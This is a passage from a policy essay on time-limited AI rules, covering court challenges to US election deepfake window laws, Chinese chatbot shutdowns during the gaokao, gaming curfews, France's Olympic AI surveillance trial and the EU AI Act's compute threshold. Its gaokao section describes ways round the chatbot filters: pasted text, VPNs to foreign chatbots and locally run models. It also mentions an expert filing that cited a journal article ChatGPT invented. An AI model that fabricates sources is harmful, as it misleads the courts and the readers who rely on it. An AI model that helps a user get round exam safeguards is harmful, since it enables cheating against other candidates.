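Strict scrutiny therefore applied, as both sides agreed. Mendez found that California met the first half of the test because it had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes. He cited *Burson* on protecting voters from confusion, research on how deepfakes affect voters, and the fake Biden phone calls in New Hampshire in 2024.

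The judge found that the law was not narrowly tailored, because California had options that would restrict less speech. It already had laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. It could have banned only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue. It could also have funded public education or left the job to fact-checkers. The state's expert said that deepfakes stick in the mind and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which X's users write to correct misleading posts, and to Grok, the chatbot on X. In the judge's view, California had not shown that such methods would fail.

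AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a label, but the judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke." The label had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as the biggest text in the video, so it would often have filled the screen.

Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's own supporters and put off everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. When the judge asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, which Newsom had promised to outlaw, California's lawyer took no position.

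The court did not consider the length of the window. The law defined the 120 days precisely, and its problems came mostly from vaguer wording elsewhere. Shortening the period to 30 days would not have clarified "electoral prospects" or reduced the size of the satire label. But it might have helped California on tailoring. The state's best answer to the fact-checking argument was that corrections come too late, which is hard to believe of a fake that appears 17 weeks before the vote.

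Judge Mendez's order on AB 2839 stops California from enforcing the law against the named challengers, so reports that he struck it down are slightly too strong, though anyone else the state sued would surely cite the ruling. He blocked AB 2655 on the ground that Section 230, a federal law, prevents states from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the answering brief from March 2026 covers AB 2655, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The appeals court has apparently not yet ruled.

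### *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in a case brought by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also challenged California's law. The act banned people from distributing realistic fakes in political advertising with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the ruling at length.

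Park applied strict scrutiny for much the same reasons as Mendez. Hawaii did not deny that less restrictive measures existed, but argued that they would be less effective. Its own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, but said that teaching it would take more resources than a ban. Park answered that a state can't restrict speech to save effort.

Hawaii also conceded that much of what Act 191 covered would already be defamation, and another state law already punished false information about the time and place of voting. Park found the act vague too, because speakers had to guess how risky a post was, and officials could judge that risk differently depending on which side the post favored.

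These rulings leave open whether fact-checking can counter a good deepfake. In both cases the experts disagreed, and the state lost partly because it had the burden of proof. The two cases are also not fully independent, since lawyers from Alliance Defending Freedom worked on both and much of the expert argument overlapped. Another state with stronger evidence and a narrower law might do better.

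California and Hawaii have since turned to laws that do not single out election deepfakes. Axios reports that California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images and that Hawaii has banned ads that use deepfakes of people without their consent.

### Minnesota's ban is still in force

The dispute over Minnesota's deepfake ban involved the same video and much of the same argument, but no court has decided whether the ban is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person it shows, with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. A first offence usually carries up to 90 days in jail or a $1,000 fine, and a candidate for state or local office who is found guilty forfeits the nomination or the office, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*.

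Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled repost of the Harris video. On February 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the region refused to block the law while their case continued. Kohls had no standing (the right to bring the case) because the law covers only videos that a reasonable person would believe, and he had labelled his as parody. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label, but she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they do not sit "to dispense guidance" on questions they don't need to decide.

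The "parody" label put the video outside Minnesota's ban but was too small to satisfy California's law. Minnesota's approach seems more sensible, but it gives little protection to people who repost a video after someone else has removed the label.

The state's attorney general filed two expert statements arguing that free speech alone could not counter deepfakes, and one of them cited a journal article that ChatGPT had made up. The trial judge excluded that statement, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The appeals court has since refused a rehearing, and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by X.

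X has made little progress either. In December 2025 a judge threw out its claim that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law but did not address its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. FindLaw reports that the judge put the First Amendment claim on hold. The challengers are partly responsible for the delay, because Kohls and Franson agreed to pause their case during the appeal. The appeals judges thought that case could otherwise have reached a final ruling by then. Still, a rule that matters for a few weeks at a time can be in force for several elections before a court decides whether it is lawful.

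### Who has enforced these laws

Very few people seem to have faced a penalty under an American election window. Prosecutors do not appear to have brought a widely reported case under the Texas ban in seven years, or under Minnesota's in three, though there was plenty of AI-made material in the 2026 campaign for them to examine. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions videos of Spencer Pratt saving Los Angeles as Batman, and fake footage of Representative Thomas Massie in a three-way relationship with two Democratic congresswomen. The Batman videos are obviously fake, and in most states a campaign can legally run even a convincing fake if it labels it.

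South Korea has a much longer record of enforcement than American states. Its election commission requests thousands of deletions per election, while American states mostly depend on a prosecutor or an injured candidate to act. The state laws, like South Korea's, may also have deterred some fakes, which can't be counted.

The best-known American case did not involve a deepfake law. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. New Hampshire charged him with 26 offences (Larkin, 2025, *Regulating Election Deepfakes*) under existing laws against suppressing votes and impersonating candidates.

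The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller number. A telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every charge it considered. Kramer had argued that the calls were a warning about AI, that Biden was not a declared candidate in New Hampshire, and that the primary, which the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize, was not a real election.

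The timing of the calls would probably have satisfied a window law, since two days before a vote falls inside all of the windows. But a law that protected "candidates" before an "election" could have met the same objections. New Hampshire passed two deepfake bills in the summer of 2024, a few months after the calls, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. The fine suggests that a narrow rule about caller numbers can be easier to enforce than one about a fake's effect on voters.

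### Whether there is time to answer a late fake

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports deepfake laws, argues that a fake video could appear days or hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it. That lack of time is the main reason to have a window instead of a permanent ban, since journalists and the candidate have months to expose a fake that appears in spring.

The Supreme Court considered an older version of the argument in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966). Alabama had banned election-day newspaper editorials urging people to vote a certain way, supposedly to protect voters from last-minute charges that nobody could answer. The Court pointed out that people could still make such charges the day before, and that the law then made it a crime for an editor to answer them on election day. A deepfake ban avoids the second problem, because a candidate can answer a fake with a genuine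 statement, but people can still publish fakes the day before the window opens.

That matters less if people have plenty of time to reply, but early voting can leave them less time. Minnesotans can start voting 46 days before an election, so a fake that would be harmless by November can influence votes cast in September. California mails out ballots about 29 days ahead. Because voting in these states is spread over weeks, a window of a few days before election day would miss much of it.

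Minnesota has partly adapted to this. Its 2023 ban covered the 90 days before an election, but since 2024 the general-election window has opened when absentee voting starts. This shortened the general-election ban, which in 2026 began on September 18 instead of August 5. The appeals court called the 2024 change an expansion, which is true of the period it added before party conventions. The statute sets no closing date for the general-election window, but it presumably closes on election day.

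A sensible window might open a week or two before the first ballots go out, so that people have time to answer a fake that appears just before it opens. That would be roughly 55 days before the election in Minnesota and 40 in California. Texas, where early voting in person starts 17 days before the election, could keep its present window of about 30 days. In August 2026 a Utah senator proposed a ban of similar length, covering the 45 days before a convention, primary or general election (Balderree, 2026, *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*). California's 120-day window opened about three months before the first ballot went out.

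Election windows are harder to apply to fakes posted before the window opens. Kohls posted the Harris parody 102 days before the presidential election, so a 90-day window would not have covered the original post. People could still have shared it on the eve of the vote, and a ban that stops them has to cover ordinary users as well as the maker. It may also have to cover posts left untouched for years. Alliance Defending Freedom argued that if Harris ran for governor in 2026, the 2024 parodies still online would violate AB 2839 again.

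Even a well-timed ban needs a fast remedy, because a jail sentence months later cannot undo a fake's effect on the vote. Minnesota therefore also lets prosecutors, the person depicted and injured candidates ask a judge for an order against a video. But a judge who has to decide within hours will have little evidence about who made the video or whether it is fake, and American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before a full hearing. New Hampshire's attorney general's office had a quicker option, and the day before the primary it publicly warned voters that the Biden call appeared to be artificial. There is no way to know how many of the people who answered the call heard the warning.

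## Limits by the hour: China's exam-time AI shutdowns and gaming curfews

Chinese AI companies stop their chatbots from solving exam questions during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam held each June. The exam often decides on its own where a student can study. About 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). The restrictions apply for a few hours on several days and can start and end twice in one day, whereas South Korea's ban on election deepfakes lasts 90 days.

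*科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026) describes the feared form of cheating: someone secretly photographs the paper, a helper outside gets answers from a chatbot, and the answers go back into the exam hall. Anyone who brings a phone or smart glasses into the room is already considered to be cheating, even if the device is off, according to Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*. Exam sites also use signal jammers and software that looks for odd behaviour, and Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that some Chinese internet users wondered why chatbots needed restricting as well.

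### What the companies switched off

During exam hours in June 2025, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition for everyone, according to Ding (2025) in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognized photos but refused to answer questions about pictures of test papers.

Most of the apps gave users a reason. Yuanbao and Kimi displayed a message about keeping the exam fair, and Qwen's message gave the dates, June 7 to 10. Doubao showed Ding only a message that the picture was "not in compliance with rules".

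A year later, two journalists tested the apps outside an exam site in Shenzhen (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). At 8:30 a.m. on June 7, half an hour before the first paper, they sent Doubao a page from a mock exam. On an iPhone, the app displayed a message wishing the candidates luck and saying that the feature was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each paper. On a Huawei phone, the same picture produced only a notice that its content was unacceptable and the upload had failed. Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also rejected the page once the exam had begun.

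王 (2026), in *大厂AI，激战高考*, reports that the apps could still identify scenery and food and that text chat worked normally. If that was also true of Yuanbao, Tencent's restriction was narrower than in 2025.

Most of the shutdown's five parts are simple. The condition is that a gaokao exam session is in progress, and the measure is the published timetable. Each company is in effect the decider, because its engineers program the hours. The duty is to refuse certain requests, and it ends when the session ends.

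### Blocking by the clock or by the picture

Yuanbao's 2025 restriction depended only on the time, so users could not evade it within the app by cropping or disguising a photo. But it was far too broad. It stopped tourists from translating menus and blind people from finding out what was in a tin. The registered candidates made up less than 1% of China's population, and they were the people least able to use a phone during those hours.

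Doubao and Qwen refused a picture only if it arrived during exam hours and looked like a test paper. This let a tourist's ordinary photos through. But the software can't recognize the real paper, because the questions are secret until the exam starts, so it has to refuse anything similar. Refusing the mock exam in Shenzhen was a false alarm, and presumably so were nearly all the other refusals. Someone photographing a maths problem at 10 a.m. on a Monday in June is far more likely to be a younger pupil with homework than part of a cheating ring. Asia Business Daily adds that homework apps for schoolchildren also restricted their question-answering.

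A helper could also get around the picture filter by copying the text out of a photo, which many phones can do, and pasting it into a chat window that still works. Companies can screen typed questions too, and Tencent may have done so in 2025, when Yuanbao refused exam questions, according to an employee Shan quotes. But a typed question about a falling ball looks much the same whether it comes from the gaokao or a textbook.

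Leaving text chat open had some value for candidates. One who sat the exam in 2025 told 王 that they came out of the physics paper close to collapse, expecting a score in the 70s, and turned to a chatbot before the next paper. It advised them to accept that physics was over and concentrate on what came next. The candidate found this rather obvious but steadying.

Blocking legitimate requests matters less here than it does for election speech. A pupil who can't get homework help during an exam can ask again after lunch, while a leaked answer could deprive another candidate of a university place. The picture filter still seems better than the clock-only block, provided that companies check typed questions too. The clock-only block inconveniences many more people, and if typed questions go unchecked, a helper can get round it by pasting text.

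### Order, request or voluntary action

No Chinese authority appears to have published an order requiring the shutdowns. In its yearly admissions notice, sent in January 2026, the education ministry told provincial authorities and universities to clean up the online environment around the exam, block radio signals and crack down on cheating equipment, but did not mention chatbots (教育部, 2026). At an April meeting on exam security that included the internet regulator and the police ministry, officials called for preventing high-tech cheating, according to *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination* (Zou, 2026).

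Chinese coverage also cites two other documents. 张 and colleagues cite a text from five government departments that calls for preventing the use of AI to cheat in exams, probably the Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). That plan is a broad strategy that mostly promotes AI in schools, including for setting and grading exams, and the internet regulator is not among its five issuers. The technology site IT之家 instead cites China's rules on "deep synthesis" (the official term for AI-generated media), which forbid using such services to harm the public interest. That clause is so general that it could support almost any restriction, and it doesn't specify when a company must switch anything off.

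The companies nonetheless talked as if they were waiting for instructions. On May 26, 2026, reporters asked several of them about the coming exam, according to 每日新闻摘录's *高考期间AI工具将禁用”？* (2026). Doubao's customer service expected photo-solving to be off but, like Baidu, had not yet received notice. An employee of the speech-technology company iFlytek had no firm news but thought every large model would face some limit. Three days later, state television reported that all the main platforms had promised special controls.

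The shutdown most likely came from an informal instruction, or from a consensus that officials encouraged, because companies do not usually wait for notice of their own voluntary decisions. 张 and colleagues describe it as an industry consensus, which may be accurate but incomplete. An unwritten rule is quick to introduce and easy to adjust each year, but it gives outsiders no text to check or challenge. Open Net Korea, by contrast, could quote the exact words of the deepfake ban in its complaint.

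### Who can still cheat

The shutdowns cover the best-known Chinese apps. A helper outside the exam hall could still reach a foreign chatbot through a virtual private network, which disguises where a user is connecting from, and a foreign company has little reason to follow the gaokao timetable. A helper could also download a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek in advance, and the shutdowns don't affect copies running on private computers. They therefore barely hinder a well-organized cheating ring. They mainly stop people who improvise, most of whom the phone ban and the jammers should already have stopped.

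Exam-site jammers can also affect bystanders. IT之家 reported that staff at dealerships for Harmony Intelligent Mobility, a Chinese car alliance, warned drivers that the jammers could delay driver assistance and navigation and stop them from unlocking their cars remotely.

No study seems to have measured whether the shutdowns reduce cheating. A company that keeps the pictures it refuses could try, by checking them against the published exam papers and counting how many showed real gaokao questions and arrived before the exam ended. But a count near zero would be hard to interpret, because cheats who know about the shutdown would cheat by other means. The best evidence on the measured effects of hourly limits on a digital service comes from video games.

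### South Korea's midnight curfew

Governments in South Korea and China have both restricted when children can play online games.

| Rule | Players covered | When they could not play |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, November 2011 to the end of 2021 | Under 16 | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| China, from November 2019 | Under 18 | 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., or after 90 minutes in a day (three hours on public holidays) |
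| China, from September 2021 | Under 18 | Any time except 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays |

South Korean legislators wanted children to sleep more and spend less time on games, so they required game companies to identify players under 16 and disconnect them at midnight. Companies checked ages with national identity numbers, so a child who knew a parent's number could keep playing. The curfew also did not cover mobile games, just as smartphones were spreading through Korean schools.

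*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a large annual national survey of teenagers' health and habits to compare age groups that the curfew covered with older teenagers. It concluded that the curfew had no practical effect on how much time its targets spent online. Critics often quoted another estimate, that the curfew added about a minute and a half of sleep a night.

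The average could be that small even if the curfew helped some children, because most children under 16 were not playing at midnight anyway. If one child in 20 would otherwise have been playing then, and each of those slept half an hour longer, the average across all children would rise by a minute and a half. Even in that case, the curfew applied to every child in order to help a few. The survey also covered internet use in general, so its results can't distinguish a child who went to bed from one who switched to videos.

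South Korea's curfew also affected play outside its hours. Microsoft restricted its South Korean gaming accounts to adults instead of building a system to disconnect children at midnight. When Minecraft moved to those accounts in 2021, a game that children play all over the world became officially adults-only in South Korea. The outcry helped bring about the curfew's repeal, which took effect at the end of that year. The Constitutional Court had upheld the curfew in 2014, so pressure to end it had to be political. Families can still ask companies to set a child's playing hours under a voluntary system.

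### China's playtime limits

China's limits were much stricter, and companies had to check players' real names and identity numbers against official records. The largest study is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). It compares how common heavy play was before and after the 2019 limits, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China from Unity, whose software many game studios use.

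Heavy play did not fall after the limits came in. An account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in any given week, but the researchers did not interpret this as a real increase because they had decided in advance that anything less than a doubling would be too small to matter in practice. A further check on the 2021 limits also showed no sign of a reduction.

The study's main weakness is that its records did not include players' ages, although the limits applied only to minors. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and the rule halved the number of minors who played heavily, heavy play overall would fall by only 5%, and a modest increase among adults would hide the drop. The result is good evidence that the limits did not greatly change gaming in China as a whole, at least in games built with Unity's software, but much weaker evidence about their effect on children.

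Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, the first month of the stricter limits, down from 6.4% a year earlier. In November 2022 an industry body said that more than three-quarters of minors played for less than three hours a week, and that the problem of gaming addiction among them was basically solved.

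These figures have the opposite weakness, because Tencent could count a player as a minor only if the account was registered to one. A 14-year-old on a grandparent's account counted as an adult. Some children used a relative's identity, and others rented adult accounts online, at one point for about 33 yuan ($5) for two hours. Tencent took legal action against rental sites and had begun using face scans to check adult accounts that were active late at night, but a willing grandparent can complete the scan for a child.

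The Chinese limits probably reduced children's play, at least on the big companies' games, but by less than Tencent's figures suggest. It would be surprising if an almost total ban, backed by identity checks and face scans, had no effect. Nobody has shown how much of the lost gaming time went to sleep or homework and how much went to other apps.

### Why an exam suits a window better than bedtime does

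The gaming studies help explain why a nightly curfew is hard to run, and an exam shutdown avoids several of those difficulties. However, the studies cannot show that exam shutdowns work.

One difference between gaming curfews and exam-time shutdowns is displacement. A child who can't play at midnight can play at 10 p.m., or watch videos instead, and may sleep no better. A gaokao candidate can't move the exam to a time when Doubao is answering questions, and answers that arrive after the paper ends are useless. The exam shutdown therefore covers almost exactly the hours in which the harm can happen. An election window matches the period of harm less closely, since a fake posted before it opens can still influence voters months later.

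Both gaming rules also required companies to work out who was a child, and children got round them mostly by pretending to be adults. The exam shutdown applies to every user, so borrowing a grandparent's account doesn't help. Companies can include everyone because the window is short, whereas few adults would accept a chatbot that refused to read photos every night. The gaokao papers take up fewer than 20 hours a year, compared with about 2,200 for the South Korean curfew.

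The exam is harder to protect in one respect, because a gaming curfew can do some good if most children obey it, whereas one helper with a downloaded model can supply answers to a whole ring of candidates. Those candidates also have far more to gain than a child who wants another hour of play, and they know the date of the gaokao a year ahead, which gives them time to prepare.

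## France's time-limited trial of AI video surveillance for the Olympics

Unlike election bans and exam shutdowns, which restrict AI for a limited time, France's 2023 trial temporarily allowed a kind of AI surveillance that was otherwise unlawful. Police and transport companies could use it only at certain large events, until March 31, 2025. The software analyses live video from security cameras and alerts a person when it detects something like a dangerously dense crowd. This appeals to SNCF, the national railway, because it has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

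Cities such as Nice and Marseille had begun buying similar systems years earlier. In July 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, concluded that police could not use them without a specific law, and France passed one for the 2024 Paris Olympics. This history comes from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation that Parliament required.

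### What Article 10 allowed

Article 10 of *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (Journal officiel, 2023) covered sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances left them particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Police could use the software at the venue, around it, and on the transport and roads serving it. The trial extended well beyond the Olympics. The software was first used live at a Black Eyed Peas concert in April 2024, and later at the Cannes film festival and several Christmas markets.

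A decree of August 2023 listed the eight things that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive area
- people on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data (bodily or behavioural features that identify a person). The software could not connect to other databases of personal data, and an alert alone could not justify an arrest or prosecution. The software could flag a suitcase but not search for its owner. After an alert, a human operator could still follow someone from camera to camera by eye, as before.

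The prefect, the state's representative in each département, decided whether to allow the surveillance and had to publish an authorisation that gave reasons and named the event, the area and the dates. Each authorisation lasted up to a month and could be renewed. In Paris, the police prefect made the decision, and his own force was one of the main users.

France's Constitutional Council upheld Article 10 of the law on May 17, 2023, but with reservations (Conseil constitutionnel, *Loi relative aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024*, 2023). The law said that a prefect "may" withdraw an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer apply. Under one of the Council's reservations, the prefect must withdraw it immediately.

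Other Olympic security measures in the same law, such as the Paris police prefect's extra powers over neighbouring départements, ended on September 15, 2024, a week after the Paralympics closed. The video trial ran for another six and a half months, evidently because legislators also wanted to see how the software would perform at ordinary events.

### What the software could and could not detect

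By the end of 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes had used the software at 33 events. At its largest, the trial covered about 70 places and 800 cameras. The contracts cost roughly €880,000. Nearly all the results concern software from one company, Wintics, because only Cannes used a competitor, Videtics. The Comité d'évaluation found large differences between the types of detection.

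| What the software looked for | Example of results | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People in forbidden areas | RATP, Olympics: 324 of 1,546 alerts false | Mostly good, though shadows and passengers leaving trains caused false alarms |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Good |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics: 401 alerts, 42 false | Mostly good, but weaker where people stood very close together |
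| Sudden crowd movements | SNCF: two alerts | Too few to judge |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics: 151 of 193 alerts false | Uneven, with benches, puddles and seated people mistaken for luggage |
| Weapons | Cannes only | Poor in May, better by December |
| Fires | Paris police, Paralympics: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very poor, with car lights and shop signs mistaken for flames |
| Fallen people | Paris police gave up before live use | Very poor, with a pavement in Cannes mistaken for a person |

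The software did best at geometric tasks, such as detecting whether a person had crossed a line. Abandoned bags were harder because the software had to determine that a bag had no owner nearby, and the owner may be sitting just outside the picture. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false, 81 were correct detections of cleaning equipment, and 21 were worth looking at.

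Some of the good results are less impressive than they look. Operators often set the thresholds high to avoid getting too many alerts. RATP set the speed for a crowd movement so high that it got no such alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. The figures for false alarms also don't measure how many incidents the software missed. To count those, people would have had to watch the same video and note every real incident. The committee repeatedly asked for this, but the organisations did it rarely or not at all.

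During the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. The weapon detector reacted to people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, and missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. By the time of the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it was detecting soldiers' rifles. Officers also went to the funfair after it detected a sword, which turned out to be a blunt katana won at a stall.

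### Correct alerts that nobody needed

Even correct alerts were seldom useful. RATP's software raised 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, and staff passed 14 of them to the security control room. Many of the people flagged as intruders on railway and metro tracks were the operators' own workers. Over the whole trial, the Paris police attributed one intervention to the software and SNCF attributed seven. These numbers understate its value somewhat, since an operator can often check an alert on screen and dismiss it. The Paris police counted 55 alerts during the Paralympics that led the control room to act.

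Parliament had justified the trial by the exceptional risks of the Olympics, but the Comité d'évaluation found that the software was less useful there than at everyday events, because the Games had so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers. One camera, for example, watched a side entrance that police officers were already guarding.

The exception was Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software monitored a large uninhabited area near the Olympic site that had no permanent patrols. Drones could check alerts, and officers on bicycles could respond. The software seems to help most where there are too few staff to watch an area but enough to reach it quickly, conditions more typical of a railway depot on an ordinary night than of an Olympic stadium.

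### How the end date held, and how the government tried to move it

Article 10 required an evaluation by December 31, 2024, three months before the trial ended. The evaluation committee's report is dated January 2025, which left Parliament less time to act. The committee declined to recommend dropping, extending or keeping the system, calling that a political choice.

The government chose to extend the trial until 2027 by adding an amendment to a transport security bill already before Parliament, as the member of parliament Mickaël Bouloux recounts in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*. The lower house gave the bill its final approval on March 18, 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports*, 2025). The trial expired thirteen days later, while the bill was still awaiting the Constitutional Council's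 review.

On April 24 the Council struck out the extension because it lacked even an indirect link to the original bill, which the French constitution requires of an amendment, according to a later court brief by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The decision was not based on privacy or on how well the software worked. The rest of the bill became law on April 28 as *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025).

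The sunset clause worked partly by luck, because this objection would not have arisen if the government had put the same extension in a suitable bill a few months earlier. The short gap between the evaluation and the end date probably encouraged the shortcut, because a separate bill would have taken longer.

The next attempt to extend the trial came in Article 35 of a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. According to a Senate report, negotiators from the two houses agreed on that article and on more ethics support for the staff involved. Both houses still have to approve the text before it becomes law, and opponents can ask the Constitutional Council to review it, as more than 60 deputies did in 2023.

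The 2030 Games run from February 1 to 17 and the Paralympics from March 1 to 10, according to the Assemblée nationale. A speaker told the lower house's law committee that the trial dates in the bill did not extend that far, according to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale. The speaker still supported the extension because there had been too little time to prepare before the 2024 Games, and starting early would avoid repeating that mistake. This is a sensible reason to test early, but Parliament would have to extend the trial again before anyone could use the software at the 2030 Games, the event that justified the extension.

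### Did the Olympics open the door?

Before the law passed, La Quadrature du Net (2023) told legislators that the bill would legalise automated surveillance under the label of an experiment. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank, called it a "pseudo-experiment". Critics worry that a huge event makes exceptional measures easy to accept, and that by the time it ends, the staff are trained and the public is used to being watched. CNIL had warned in 2019 that experiments must not be a way of getting people used to intrusive surveillance.

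The case for the trial is that a temporary permission with a compulsory public evaluation lets legislators see how the software performs in real conditions, such as a station in the rain. Under a ban, they would have had to rely on laboratory tests and on the companies selling the software.

The trial did produce that knowledge. The evaluation reports failures openly and would be useful to anyone considering fire-detection software for street cameras. The committee also found no use of the software outside the legal limits on events, places and types of detection. When fibre-optic cables were being damaged at Versailles, police decided against using the software to find the cause because they doubted that the law allowed it, and staff identified a stone marten by watching the footage themselves.

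It is much less clear that the knowledge affected what politicians did next. A Sénat report concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured an extension. An Assemblée nationale report also found it too early to judge and favoured an extension. Both were right that the evidence was limited. But an evaluation will rarely end a trial if unclear results are treated as a reason to continue, just as good results are.

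Article 10 set no minimum performance standard for the software. Parliament could have made each type of detection lapse unless it met one, such as a maximum share of false alarms and a minimum share of staged incidents detected. Based on the January 2025 results, detection of fires and fallen people would have lapsed, detection of abandoned objects probably would have too, and detection of intrusions into forbidden areas might well have continued.

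The critics' prediction has held up fairly well, though not completely. The trial never became permanent or included facial recognition, and it stopped on the promised day. But on June 12, 2023, less than a month after the law passed and before any test, the Senate adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public places. The transport bill also proposed a new trial of video analysis for judicial requests, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Note sur l'article 9 de la proposition de loi* (2024). The attempt to justify an extension by citing a Games it would not cover suggests that the event was more an opportunity to introduce the software than the reason for it.

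The end date of a temporary permission matters only if someone enforces the ban that otherwise applies. The Comité d'évaluation heard that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems outside the trial. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent of the extension complained that towns had such software even though the law allowed it only for events like the Olympics.

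### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The French trial excluded live facial recognition, which EU law lets police use in limited cases. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) bans police from using it in public places except for three purposes: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life; and looking for suspects in certain serious crimes. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and police can use the exceptions only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it.

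Each use needs advance authorisation from a court or an independent authority, with limits on the time, the area and the people sought. This is better than having a police prefect authorise the prefect's own force. Unlike the French trial, these rules have no overall end date, so the pressure to stop has to come from the limits on each use.

In an urgent case, police can start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Some provision of this kind is hard to avoid, because police may need to act before a hearing can be held, as in a kidnapping. But the 24-hour limit applies only to making the request, and a football match or protest march can be over long before a decision is made. Officers can also remember who was there after the results are deleted.

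## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act also has a rule for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a company uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and gives the company extra safety duties. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models.

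Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, when observers thought that only a couple of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, had passed it. The negotiators expected the number to change. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes it as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of the law, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

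### How a model comes under the rules

Training compute is a proxy for the legal test, which is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company can't be sure of that before it has trained the model, and may prefer not to test for it afterwards. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to meet the test unless the company shows otherwise.

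Companies count the operations used to train their own models. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies book computing capacity well in advance, the Commission asks in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) for an estimate before the main training run starts, so a company may have to report a model before it exists. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

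If a company does not report a model, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the company. But it has to learn of the model first. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, especially undeclared ones.

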